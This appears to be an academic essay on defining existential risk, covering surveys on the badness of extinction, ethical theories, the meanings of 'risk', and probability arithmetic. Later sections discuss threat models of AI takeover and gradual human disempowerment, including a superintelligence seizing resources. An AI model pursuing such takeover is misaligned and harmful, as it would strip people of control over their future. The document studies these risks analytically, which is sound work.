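Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. The researchers classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference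 between 80% and everyone dying.

They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. They then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
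| Catastrophes kill people, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Catastrophes sterilise people and kill nobody | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. The zebra and sterilisation versions, which reduce the immediate harm to people, each roughly doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Among Americans, the effect of the sterilisation version was small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, people who work on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

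The low figures in the top row do not show that most people hold an equivalence view. Let each percentage point of the population killed count as one unit of badness, and let *L* be the additional badness of extinction itself. Going from no catastrophe to 80% dead adds 80 units, and going from 80% to 100% adds 20 + *L*, so the second step is greater only if *L* is more than 60. A participant could believe that losing the future is as bad as killing half the people on Earth (*L* = 50) and still give the majority answer. With Parfit's figure of 99%, *L* would have to be more than 98, so even fewer people would probably have agreed with him.

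The version with the wonderful future also added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so participants may have been moved by the lost culture as well as the lost happiness.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) gives better evidence that many people believe in some further loss. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. On average, participants judged extinction to be bad even if it involved no suffering. But in three surveys in the United States and China, only 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad, and the rest called it good. A definition that assumes extinction is bad therefore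 includes a value judgement that roughly three in ten respondents did not share.

### Adding up every life

Views about extinction are easier to compare if we apply them to the same three futures. In a painless end, everyone freely stops having children and the last people die comfortably. In a peaceful replacement, humanity ends the same way, but conscious machines take over the planet and flourish. In a permanent tyranny, humanity lasts as long as it otherwise would, but under a regime that nobody can overthrow and that makes most lives poor or miserable.

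Total utilitarians add up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, counting lives worse than nothing as negative. They would see the painless end as a huge loss if future lives would have been good on the whole. They would see no loss in the replacement if the machines' welfare added up to at least as much, which is why Shiller's case for artificial successors draws on this view.

"Everyone" includes animals, which makes the verdict on human extinction less certain than it looks. Mogensen reports that land vertebrates have declined in number by an average of 28% over about forty years. Without people, there might be far more wild animals. If their lives are barely worth living, enough of them could still outweigh a smaller number of excellent human lives, which is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If their lives are worse than nothing, the decline in their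 numbers is a reason to favour human survival. Total utilitarians can therefore disagree about whether our extinction would be bad.

A small change to total utilitarianism can reverse its verdict on tyranny. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, so a life that is barely worth living doesn't improve the world. Suppose a trillion people live under the tyranny with a welfare of 5 each. A total utilitarian counts this as +5 trillion and prefers it to extinction. With a critical level of 10, each life counts as −5 and the total is −5 trillion, so extinction would be better.

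### Counting only what is bad for somebody

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who never exist miss nothing, so the philosopher Jan Narveson concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going, and he would see nothing bad in its painless end.

Critics say that many who hold such views should go further and welcome extinction. People with these views often also accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. Some future people are bound to be miserable. The philosopher Nils Holtug argues that, under this asymmetry, their misery would count against continuing the species, while the happiness of everyone else would not count in its favor.

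Mogensen replies that Holtug assumes that adding something neutral to something bad always leaves a bad total. People who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this, as three possible worlds show. The numbers are lifetime welfare.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World B is not worse than A, because it only adds lives worth living. World C seems better than B, because the same people exist and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. World C is therefore not worse than A, even though it adds one miserable person and one happy one. The philosopher John Broome calls the neutrality of happy lives "greedy", because it can cancel out bad things.

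Under the asymmetry, adding happy people can cancel out good things too. Suppose Afryea is alone with a welfare of 5, and we could raise her to 6 while adding Beom-seok at 1. A world with both of them at 5 would be better than that, since it is equal and has more total welfare. But this equal world only adds a happy person to the original, so it is no better. Raising Afryea to 6 and adding Beom-seok at 1 therefore isn't an improvement on the original either, although Afryea gains and nobody is harmed. If humanity's survival brought some extra good, such as the continuation of art, adding billions of happy people might cancel that good in the same way. Supporters of the asymmetry can avoid saying that extinction would be better than survival, but they may find it hard to say that it would be worse.

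People who hold a strict person-affecting view would not object to the replacement if living people freely chose it. It is harder than it seems for them to object to a permanent tyranny. The tyranny would plainly be bad for people alive at the takeover, and for anyone born later whose life was worse than nothing. But it would also change who met whom, and so which children were born. Someone with a poor life that was still worth living would not have existed without the regime, so it is hard to say that the regime was bad for her. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people would say that a permanent tyranny was bad for everyone who lived under it, which counts against the strict view.

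### Putting suffering first

Negative utilitarians judge outcomes by how much suffering they contain and do not let happiness make up for it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to approve of a weapon that killed every human instantly and painlessly, since everyone would otherwise have suffered at some point.

Mogensen objects that animals would go on suffering after the weapon had killed us. The theory therefore favours the end of all beings that can suffer, and human extinction might or might not reduce total suffering. The brightening Sun will boil the seas in one to two billion years, ending the suffering of any animals left on Earth. If humans survive, they may have carried life and suffering to other planets by then, but they may also have learned to prevent much of it.

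Few philosophers now accept negative utilitarianism, but many think that suffering matters somewhat more than happiness. On these milder views, a sufficiently happy future could still be worth having. A strict negative utilitarian would prefer a lifeless planet to one with flourishing machines that sometimes suffered, and would think permanent tyranny far worse than painless extinction. If negative utilitarians had written the standard definition of existential catastrophe, it might have centered on tyranny and left out extinction.

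### Humanity as something to keep

Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Mogensen connects this view with the conservatism of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. For example, a village might refuse to cut down an old oak to make room for a finer tree. This conservatism explains why many people want humanity to last but do not want as many people as possible alive at once.

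A conservative would regret the painless end, and also the replacement, even if the machines were happier than we are. Frick bases humanity's value on its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, so he might find the loss smaller if the machines had these too. Under the tyranny, humanity would survive, but without the flourishing he wants for it.

Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would not be a special tragedy, because the species that committed it had lost its worthy status. Mogensen cites this as a reason to doubt that humanity deserves to be conserved. But the victims were as much a part of humanity as the murderers, and it would be strange if the crime against them made humanity less worth conserving.

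Mogensen's stronger objection is that people are driving many other species to extinction, and a conservative who values species for their own sake has the same sort of reason to protect them. If humanity's survival causes thousands of other species to die out, the conservative has to explain why ours should come first. Frick could point to our unusual capacities, but then the argument relies on how valuable humanity is, as well as on the case for keeping what we have.

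James Fanciullo argues in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* against all views that value humanity itself in addition to the welfare of future people. These two values could conflict in the Hell on Earth scenario, where the value of humanity itself might be a reason to keep creating people whose lives would be wretched.

### What the living may owe the dead

The philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argued in 2020 that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our ancestors. They gave up comfort, health and sometimes their lives for posterity, and ending humanity would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Torres quotes a related claim by the nuclear-age philosopher Günther Anders that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember them.

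Most of the dead are already forgotten, so Anders's point applies to few of them. The argument from sacrifice does apply to the forgotten, but it has limits too. A woman who went hungry in 1840 so that her children could eat got what she wanted when they grew up, and she probably never thought about the year 2500. The argument works better for people who meant to help people in the distant future, such as those who planted forests or built libraries to last for centuries. Even then, we don't feel bound by everything the dead hoped for, since many of them died for empires and creeds we have given up.

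Someone who accepts such obligations would object to the painless end. They might accept the replacement if the machines valued what our ancestors had done and carried it on. They would have a particular complaint against the tyranny, because so many people have died to free their descendants from regimes like it.

### The verdicts compared

The last column works out what each view implies about tyranny and does not report what its defenders have written.

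| View | Painless end | Replacement by flourishing successors | Permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Very bad, if the future would have been good on the whole | No loss, if their total welfare is as high | Bad, but better than extinction if total welfare stays above zero |
| Person-affecting | Not bad | Not bad, if nobody is forced | Bad for people alive at the takeover, unclear for many born later |
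| Suffering-focused | Good, if it reduces suffering overall | Bad to the extent that they suffer | Much worse than extinction |
| Final value of humanity | Bad | Still a loss, perhaps a smaller one | Humanity survives without flourishing |
| Obligations to past people | Wrongs those who made sacrifices for posterity | Depends on whether they carry on our ancestors' work | Undoes what many people died for |

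In Torres's scheme, person-affecting theorists hold equivalence views, and Frick and people who stress obligations to the dead hold further-loss views. Suffering-focused theorists are often pro-extinctionists. Total utilitarians usually hold a further-loss view but would become pro-extinctionists if they came to expect more misery than happiness.

Tyranny is the only one of the three futures that supporters of all five views have some reason to condemn. They disagree about extinction, the standard example of an existential catastrophe.

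### Whether the usual definitions belong to one group

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp call the most influential way of studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. They object that few people hold this set of views, and that a definition based on lost potential builds those views into the measurement of risk.

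They propose to separate the ethics from the analysis. Some scholars would study whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society would be good, while others would study how extinction or a global catastrophe might happen. A virologist could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus would kill everyone without deciding whether unborn people matter.

The experiments give Cremer and Kemp some support, since the people who work on existential risk answered Parfit's question differently from the public. But Cremer and Kemp overstate how closely a definition in terms of lost value depends on total utilitarianism. Although most writers have used such definitions with something like total utilitarianism in mind, *V* in Greaves's inequality can also stand for value as Frick or a perfectionist understands it.

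The formula does require extinction to be very bad, because Greaves uses it as the benchmark for judging other events. Suppose that someone values the future at 100 and thinks that painless extinction would reduce this only to 95. Under Greaves's 90% threshold, any event that reduces the value by more than 4.5, which is 90% of the loss from extinction, is then an existential catastrophe. A bad recession might qualify. For people who doubt that extinction would be very bad because humans harm animals, Greaves suggests using the value of human lives alone as the benchmark. People who give priority to suffering would need another benchmark, and she leaves the details open.

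### Whether a definition can be free of values

Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition of "existential catastrophe" might have advantages, because some scientists avoid openly evaluative language and people with different values could use the same definition.

Greaves is not convinced by either point. Scientists can let the evaluative concept guide their choice of topics and then study each one in neutral terms, such as how a regime might use AI to make itself permanent. As for disagreement, people who share a descriptive definition will agree about which events are existential catastrophes but not about how bad those events are, whereas people who share an evaluative definition will agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but not about which events qualify. She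 thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion.

A descriptive definition is better for comparing estimates. Under an evaluative definition, such as that of normative extinction, two forecasters could expect the same future and still give different figures.

Greaves also notes that definitions based on premature extinction are the only purely descriptive ones in use, and that they leave out disasters such as tyranny. But these definitions are less descriptive than she suggests, because choosing a baseline for "premature" is a value judgment. Giving a date instead would avoid that judgment.

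Human extinction can be defined without a value judgment, for example as no member of *Homo sapiens* being alive at the end of 2100. A definition of existential catastrophe can use value-free wording, but it still depends on a value judgment. Doctors define obesity in adults as a body mass index of 30 or more, which anyone can check with scales and a tape measure. But they chose 30 because of what excess weight does to health, and someone who cared only about surviving a famine would have chosen a different threshold. Similarly, a list of existential catastrophes can use only observable conditions, but whoever wrote it chose those outcomes because they thought them terrible.

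The best a writer can do is describe each outcome in neutral terms, say why it is on the list and give it a separate probability. Suppose a forecaster assigns 2% to extinction with no successors, 1% to replacement by flourishing machines and 3% to permanent tyranny, and no two of these can happen together. A reader who shares Frick's values may add all three and call the risk of existential catastrophe 6%. A total utilitarian who welcomes the machines will say 5%, and someone who worries only about suffering may say 3%.

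## Stating what the risk is a probability of, and by when

Readers can add a forecaster's 2%, 1% and 3% only if all three are probabilities of separate outcomes by the same date. "Risk" does not always mean a probability. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the committee gave up after four years and advised authors to define risk in their own way and explain clearly what they meant.

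### Five meanings of "risk"

Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists the five most common technical meanings of "risk". The table rewrites the sentence "Engineered viruses are an extinction risk" to fit each meaning. The 5% in the table is invented.

| What "risk" means | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not happen | Extinction by an engineered virus may happen this century. |
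| The cause of such an event | Engineered viruses could cause human extinction this century. |
| The probability of the event | There is a 5% probability that an engineered virus will make humans extinct this century. |
| The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the severity | Extinction by an engineered virus accounts for 400 million expected deaths this century. |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | We know how likely an engineered virus is to make humans extinct, and can decide accordingly. |

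The first two versions contain no number, so someone who calls viruses an extinction risk in the second sense may agree with a critic who replies that the chance is one in a million.

The fourth version multiplies 5% by eight billion people, which gives 400 million expected deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this meaning of "risk" entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now standard in many disciplines. It suits reactors better than extinction, because two risks with the same number of expected deaths can pose very different dangers to humanity.

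The fifth version is false. According to the encyclopedia, probabilities are strictly known in textbook cases such as fair dice, but people make almost all real decisions "under uncertainty". Treating a probability as known is often a sensible simplification for a machine part with a long record of failures, but no such record exists for human extinction.

People switch between these meanings without noticing. *Extinction of the human species* quotes a 2023 open letter, signed by many leading technologists, that called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" and compared it with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The first "risk" is most naturally read as a probability, which people can lower, while pandemics and nuclear war are events or causes. The switch is unlikely to confuse readers of the letter, but it can mislead when someone argues that humanity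 faces more existential risks than it did a century ago, so existential risk must have risen. There may be more causes while the total probability has fallen, for instance because people have learned to deal with the older ones.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Two risk analysts proposed a definition that keeps the probability and the harm apart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, said that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What would the consequences be? One set of answers is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The risk is the whole list of triplets:

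*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}

A very short list of scenarios might contain a virus that kills everyone (1%, eight billion deaths and no later generations) and a nuclear war (5%, five billion deaths and a population that recovers). Multiplying gives 80 million expected deaths for the virus and 250 million for the war, so the war looks about three times as bad. Kaplan and Garrick reject this multiplication because it equates a rare, enormous loss with a likely, smaller one. They prefer to say that risk is "probability and consequence". The consequence can also have several parts, such as deaths, lost generations and the fate of any successors, which readers can weigh by their own values.

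The scenarios must not overlap, or the same future will be counted twice. They should also cover every possibility. Critics of the 1975 reactor study said they worried about the accidents its authors had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. They say there is always at least one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet.

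That evidence is very useful for reactors that have run for years without surprises, but much less useful for extinction. In 1900, a careful list of ways for humanity to end would have left out engineered viruses and nuclear winter. The technologies of 2080 have no safety record, so a list for this century needs a substantial "other" category.

### Probability without precedent

Statisticians often use "probability" to mean a frequency, the share of trials in which something happens. This works fairly well for some natural disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites an estimate that eruptions as large as Toba's happen once every 60,000 to six million years. But human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

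Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for results of this kind and keep "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give the numbers a shared meaning, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. You are 5% confident of something if you are as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower while blindfolded. This works for events that can happen only once. Ord uses "probability" in much the same way in *The Precipice*. He defines the probability of an existential catastrophe as how confident humanity should be, given its best evidence, that one will occur.

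On this reading, risk depends on what people know. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that there was no risk in reaching for his post, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer. Ordinary speech uses the word differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but faces no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes aren't poisonous.

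The two ways of speaking can give very different answers about extinction. The review puts the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. If an undetected asteroid of that size is already on course to hit us in 2090, the risk in the ordinary sense is close to certainty. The risk given what astronomers know is still 1 in 120,000, and a forecaster can only offer this second kind of figure.

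Kaplan and Garrick do not think this makes probability a matter of taste. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two rational beings with the same total knowledge must assign the same probabilities. That is an attractive ideal, but it is hard to apply to an event without precedent. Suppose two people think that the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 has been either 0.1% or 1%. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one, so our survival is some evidence for the lower rate. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the higher rate:

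*P*(1% rate, given survival) = 0.45 × *q* / (0.45 × *q* + 0.92 × (1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the probability that each person gave to the higher rate beforehand. Someone who started at 50% should now be at about 33%, and someone who started at 90% should be at about 81%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same 80 years, and they still disagree widely. Jaynes would say that their starting probabilities should also follow from shared evidence, but there is no agreed way to derive them here. A figure of 5% is therefore incomplete, like Greaves's expected value, until the speaker says whose probabilities it uses.

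A few philosophers define risk without probability. On the modal account, an event is risky if it happens in possible worlds close to ours. For example, suppose two doomsday machines each have a one-in-a-million chance of going off. The first goes off if a particular set of lottery numbers is drawn, and the second only after a long series of bizarre accidents. The first may seem riskier, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. The account explains why near misses frighten people, but it is unclear how to measure the distance between worlds, and a percentage should not be read as a measure of it.

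### The time limit

Engineers generally express a probability per unit of time, such as a year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Claims about extinction more often cover a century. To convert a constant yearly risk *p* into a risk over *n* years, work out the chance of surviving every year and subtract it from one:

Risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99.9% chance of getting through each year. Its chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the risk over a century is 9.5%. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity cannot go extinct in 2090 if it already did in 2040. The error grows with the risk. At 1% a year, multiplication gives certain extinction within a century, but the correct figure is 63%.

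If the risk is 0.1% every year, it is 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. "This century" can mean the next hundred years, over which the risk is 9.5%, or the 74 or so years left until the end of 2100, over which it is about 7.1%.

Mixed units can make the larger of two risks look smaller. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites a study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. That figure is per year, while the asteroid figure of 1 in 120,000 is per century. Over a century, the extinction figure becomes an upper limit of about 1 in 8,700. The asteroid figure is also for an impact by an asteroid a kilometre wide, which people might survive. The researcher Seth Baum adds that our ancestors' record may make the risk to us look too low, because the same natural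 disaster would now strike a civilisation with its own weaknesses.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. Suppose instead that it is 1% a year for the next ten years, while people learn to control some new technology, and then vanishes. The risk over the century is then 9.6%, almost the same as before. But nearly all the useful work now has to happen in the first decade, and a single figure for the century doesn't show that.

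A forecaster may also be unsure of the yearly rate. Kaplan and Garrick recommend giving a probability to each possible rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the risk over a century is the average of 9.5% and 63%, or about 36%. Averaging the two rates first, to get 0.55% a year, gives 42%. The first calculation is right because only one of the rates is correct, and it applies in every year.

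A very long time limit can change which event someone is talking about. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves's paper, argues that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humans, another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth can support life for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears is then e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05%. On these assumptions, intelligent life from Earth could be absent in 2100 and almost certain to return. But he guessed the average wait from the 66 million years since the dinosaurs' asteroid hit, and a single case is weak evidence for how often intelligence evolves.

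### The condition

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk analysis as an attempt to see how the future will turn out if we take a certain course of action. Claims about AI often leave out the course of action. "There is a 10% risk of extinction from superintelligence" may mean a 10% chance of extinction if someone builds a superintelligence, or a 10% chance that someone will build one and it will make us extinct.

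Suppose Carla gives a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. Dev is certain that someone will build it and gives it a 2% chance of killing everyone. Their overall figures are the same:

Carla: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%
Dev: 1.00 × 0.02 = 2%

Carla's estimate of the risk from building it is five times Dev's. A government deciding whether to allow it needs the conditional figure, and the overall figure would make the two advisers seem to agree.

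The conditional figure can mean either the risk given that someone has built superintelligence or the risk that building it would create. These can differ because superintelligence may be more likely to appear in a world where companies are racing and skimping on tests. Learning that someone has built it would then be evidence of carelessness, and the risk in that world could be higher than the risk a careful government would run by building it. The same difference, between conditioning and imaging, arises in Greaves's case of the unbreakable regime. Someone deciding what to do needs the figure from imaging, which reflects only the effects of building.

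A speaker who gives a probability should also say whether it assumes present policies or includes people's likely response to the risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a model in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, with no outside disruption except limited resources. Any probability from such a model applies only if nobody interferes. Jedlička expects a great deal of interference, because people respond to what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Likewise, people who expect superintelligence might start a conflict over it before it exists, or stop its development. A warning can therefore be correct about what would happen if people did nothing, even if it leads them to act.

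Each step in a long argument adds a condition. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route from a dangerous AI process to an existential outcome. The process has serious effects in the world, these spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails. They warn that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole route. If the route has six steps and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all six happen is about 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 26%.

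This calculation is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of losing all three would be one in a billion if the failures were independent, but one fire could destroy them all. Similarly, a disaster that has defeated every attempt to stop it has probably damaged the institutions that people would need for recovery. There may also be other routes to the same outcome, so a low probability for one route does not show that the outcome is unlikely.

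### One event or a long process

The discussion so far has treated extinction or catastrophe as happening at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions this for AI. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over the world's resources to pursue its goal. She quotes Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

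Her example is set in 2040 and combines problems that might each have been manageable alone. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash unstable financial markets, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

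A forecaster could attach a probability to the cyberattack, to the collapse or to a permanent collapse. The probability of the cyberattack would be the highest, but it would also be the least informative, because a healthier society might have recovered from the same attack within weeks. Kasirzadeh mostly uses "risk" to mean a cause and leaves the probabilities to other work, so we cannot learn from her distinction how likely either kind of catastrophe is.

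Dividing a total risk by cause can lead to double counting. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a permanent collapse by 2100, and it can happen only if there is both a major cyberattack and a general loss of trust. Either preventing the attack or restoring trust would remove the whole 2%. A table that listed 2% for cyberattacks and 2% for distrust would correctly show how much risk each remedy could remove, but adding the rows would give 4%, twice the true risk.

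Assuming a constant yearly risk is also misleading when the risk builds up gradually. If the risk starts at 0.01% a year and doubles at the end of every 20 years as society weakens, the total over a century is about 6%, with about half of that in the last 20 years. Someone who measured the risk in the first 20 years and assumed it would stay the same would forecast 1% for the century.

The two hypotheses are less distinct than they sound. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes failures with a clear trigger as decisive, but accepts that the underlying weakness builds up beforehand. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative example, weakness also builds up before a final trigger. Whether such a case counts as decisive or accumulative therefore seems to depend partly on how early the account of it starts.

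Some processes may have no trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which AI takes over more and more paid work until people cannot afford what they need to live. No single agent or defining event causes this, so a forecaster who waited for such an event would never record one, even if everyone became destitute.

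For such processes, the probability should be that of a state of affairs on a given date, such as "at the end of 2100, humans have no realistic way to regain control". The wording also has to distinguish the point of no return from the end of the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, quotes Bostrom's remark that a "whimper" might take a long time, though choices made soon could make it inevitable. If people lose their last chance to regain control in 2080 but keep most of their influence until 2150, a forecast of disempowerment by 2100 is correct only if it refers to the point of no return.

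Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they consider only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and ignore the negative feedback that might stop the slide. This overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and says that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as harms accumulate, which implies that it has some to begin with. But hardly anyone in her 2040 example resists successfully, and Jedlička is right that a slow process gives people time to form movements, pass laws and change course. Any probability given to such a process should account for the chance that they do.

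### Five percentages from one set of beliefs

Suppose a forecaster has settled all these questions. Her figures are her degrees of confidence given what she knows today, take into account how people are likely to respond, and describe the world at the end of 2100. She divides the possibilities into seven mutually exclusive outcomes. The probabilities are invented. Each of the last five columns applies a different definition, and a dash means that the outcome does not count under that definition.

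| Outcome at the end of 2100 | Probability | End of Earth-originating intelligent sentient life | No living *Homo sapiens* | Fewer than 5,000 *Homo sapiens* | Lost potential, if successors count | Three endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No humans and no successors | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A doomed remnant of 1,000 people | 1% | – | – | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Flourishing sentient AI has replaced humans | 2% | – | 2% | 2% | – | 2% |
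| Everyone has uploaded, and the uploads are sentient and flourishing | 1% | – | 1% | 1% | – | 1% |
| Humans are prosperous but permanently powerless | 4% | – | – | – | 4% | 4% |
| Humans live at subsistence level permanently | 2% | – | – | – | 2% | 2% |
| None of these | 89% | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **100%** | **1%** | **4%** | **5%** | **8%** | **11%** |

Each sum depends on some assumptions.

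- **1%.** Only the first outcome counts under Greaves's wording. The remnant does not, because its members are still alive on the date. If they were sure to die by 2130, a forecast for that year would have to include them.
- **1% + 2% + 1% = 4%.** Uploading destroys the body, uploads are not *Homo sapiens*, and the AI has left no humans alive anywhere.
- **1% + 1% + 2% + 1% = 5%.** The threshold applies to biological humans, so billions of uploads make no difference. The powerless and subsistence populations are both above 5,000.
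- **1% + 1% + 4% + 2% = 8%.** The AIs and uploads can achieve most of what humanity could have achieved. The powerless humans have lost most of their potential, however comfortable they are. A reader who thinks that comfort is enough would leave out their 4% and halve the total.
- **4% + 3% + 4% = 11%.** In Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme, extinction covers the outcomes with no living *Homo sapiens* (1% + 2% + 1%), irreversible collapse covers the remnant and permanent subsistence (1% + 2%), and disempowerment covers the powerless humans (4%). The remnant belongs under collapse because Sienicki and Sienicki do not count people who can no longer reproduce as already extinct.

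The last sum counts each outcome once, although the endpoints can overlap. The remnant and the people at subsistence level have probably also lost their influence over the future, so the probability of disempowerment, including those two outcomes, might be 7%. Adding that to 4% for extinction and 3% for collapse would give 14%, but this would count the two outcomes twice.

The 11% total also depends on counting extinction as existential even when successors flourish. Otherwise, the total would be 8%, the same as the figure for lost potential. That figure would itself rise to 11% if successors were not counted as part of humanity.

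So this forecaster can truthfully put the risk at 1% or at 11% without changing her mind about how likely any outcome is. Matching estimates from different forecasters can be just as misleading. Another forecaster might also say 4%, but mean a 4% chance that everyone dies and nothing replaces them, an outcome to which this forecaster gives a 1% chance.

"None of these" still includes disasters, such as a plague that kills half the population or a human dictator who rules the world for ever. None of the five totals includes permanent tyranny, so readers who consider it an existential catastrophe would need a separate row for it.

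The forecaster may also be unsure which row a future belongs in. If she thinks there is an even chance that the AIs in the third row feel nothing, she should split their 2% into 1% for sentient replacements and 1% for unfeeling ones. The first total then doubles to 2%, because an unfeeling AI is not sentient life. The figure for lost potential rises to 9% if a world without feeling has lost what made humanity's future valuable. The other three totals stay the same because they do not depend on whether the AIs feel anything.

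## Writing the definitions into forecasts, surveys, assessments and laws

The forecaster in that example could explain each of her five totals as she gave it. But someone who surveys hundreds of strangers or drafts a law has to choose the wording beforehand and cannot explain it to everyone who later reads the result.

### A tournament that put extinction at 5,000 people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions, and most spent dozens of hours on the work.

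The organisers counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of all living people within five years. Both rules are easy to apply, but the extinction rule gives some odd results. If the only survivors were a healthy island community of 4,000, humanity would count as extinct, even if their descendants later repopulated the Earth. If the disputed population bottleneck of 930,000 years ago happened, our ancestors may have counted as extinct for much of its 117,000 years.

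The five-year window also excludes slower disasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over several decades. Universal infertility would not qualify for a long time either, because ordinary deaths would reduce the population by only about 4% in five years.

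The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the main results. These are the medians for 2100, and the experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

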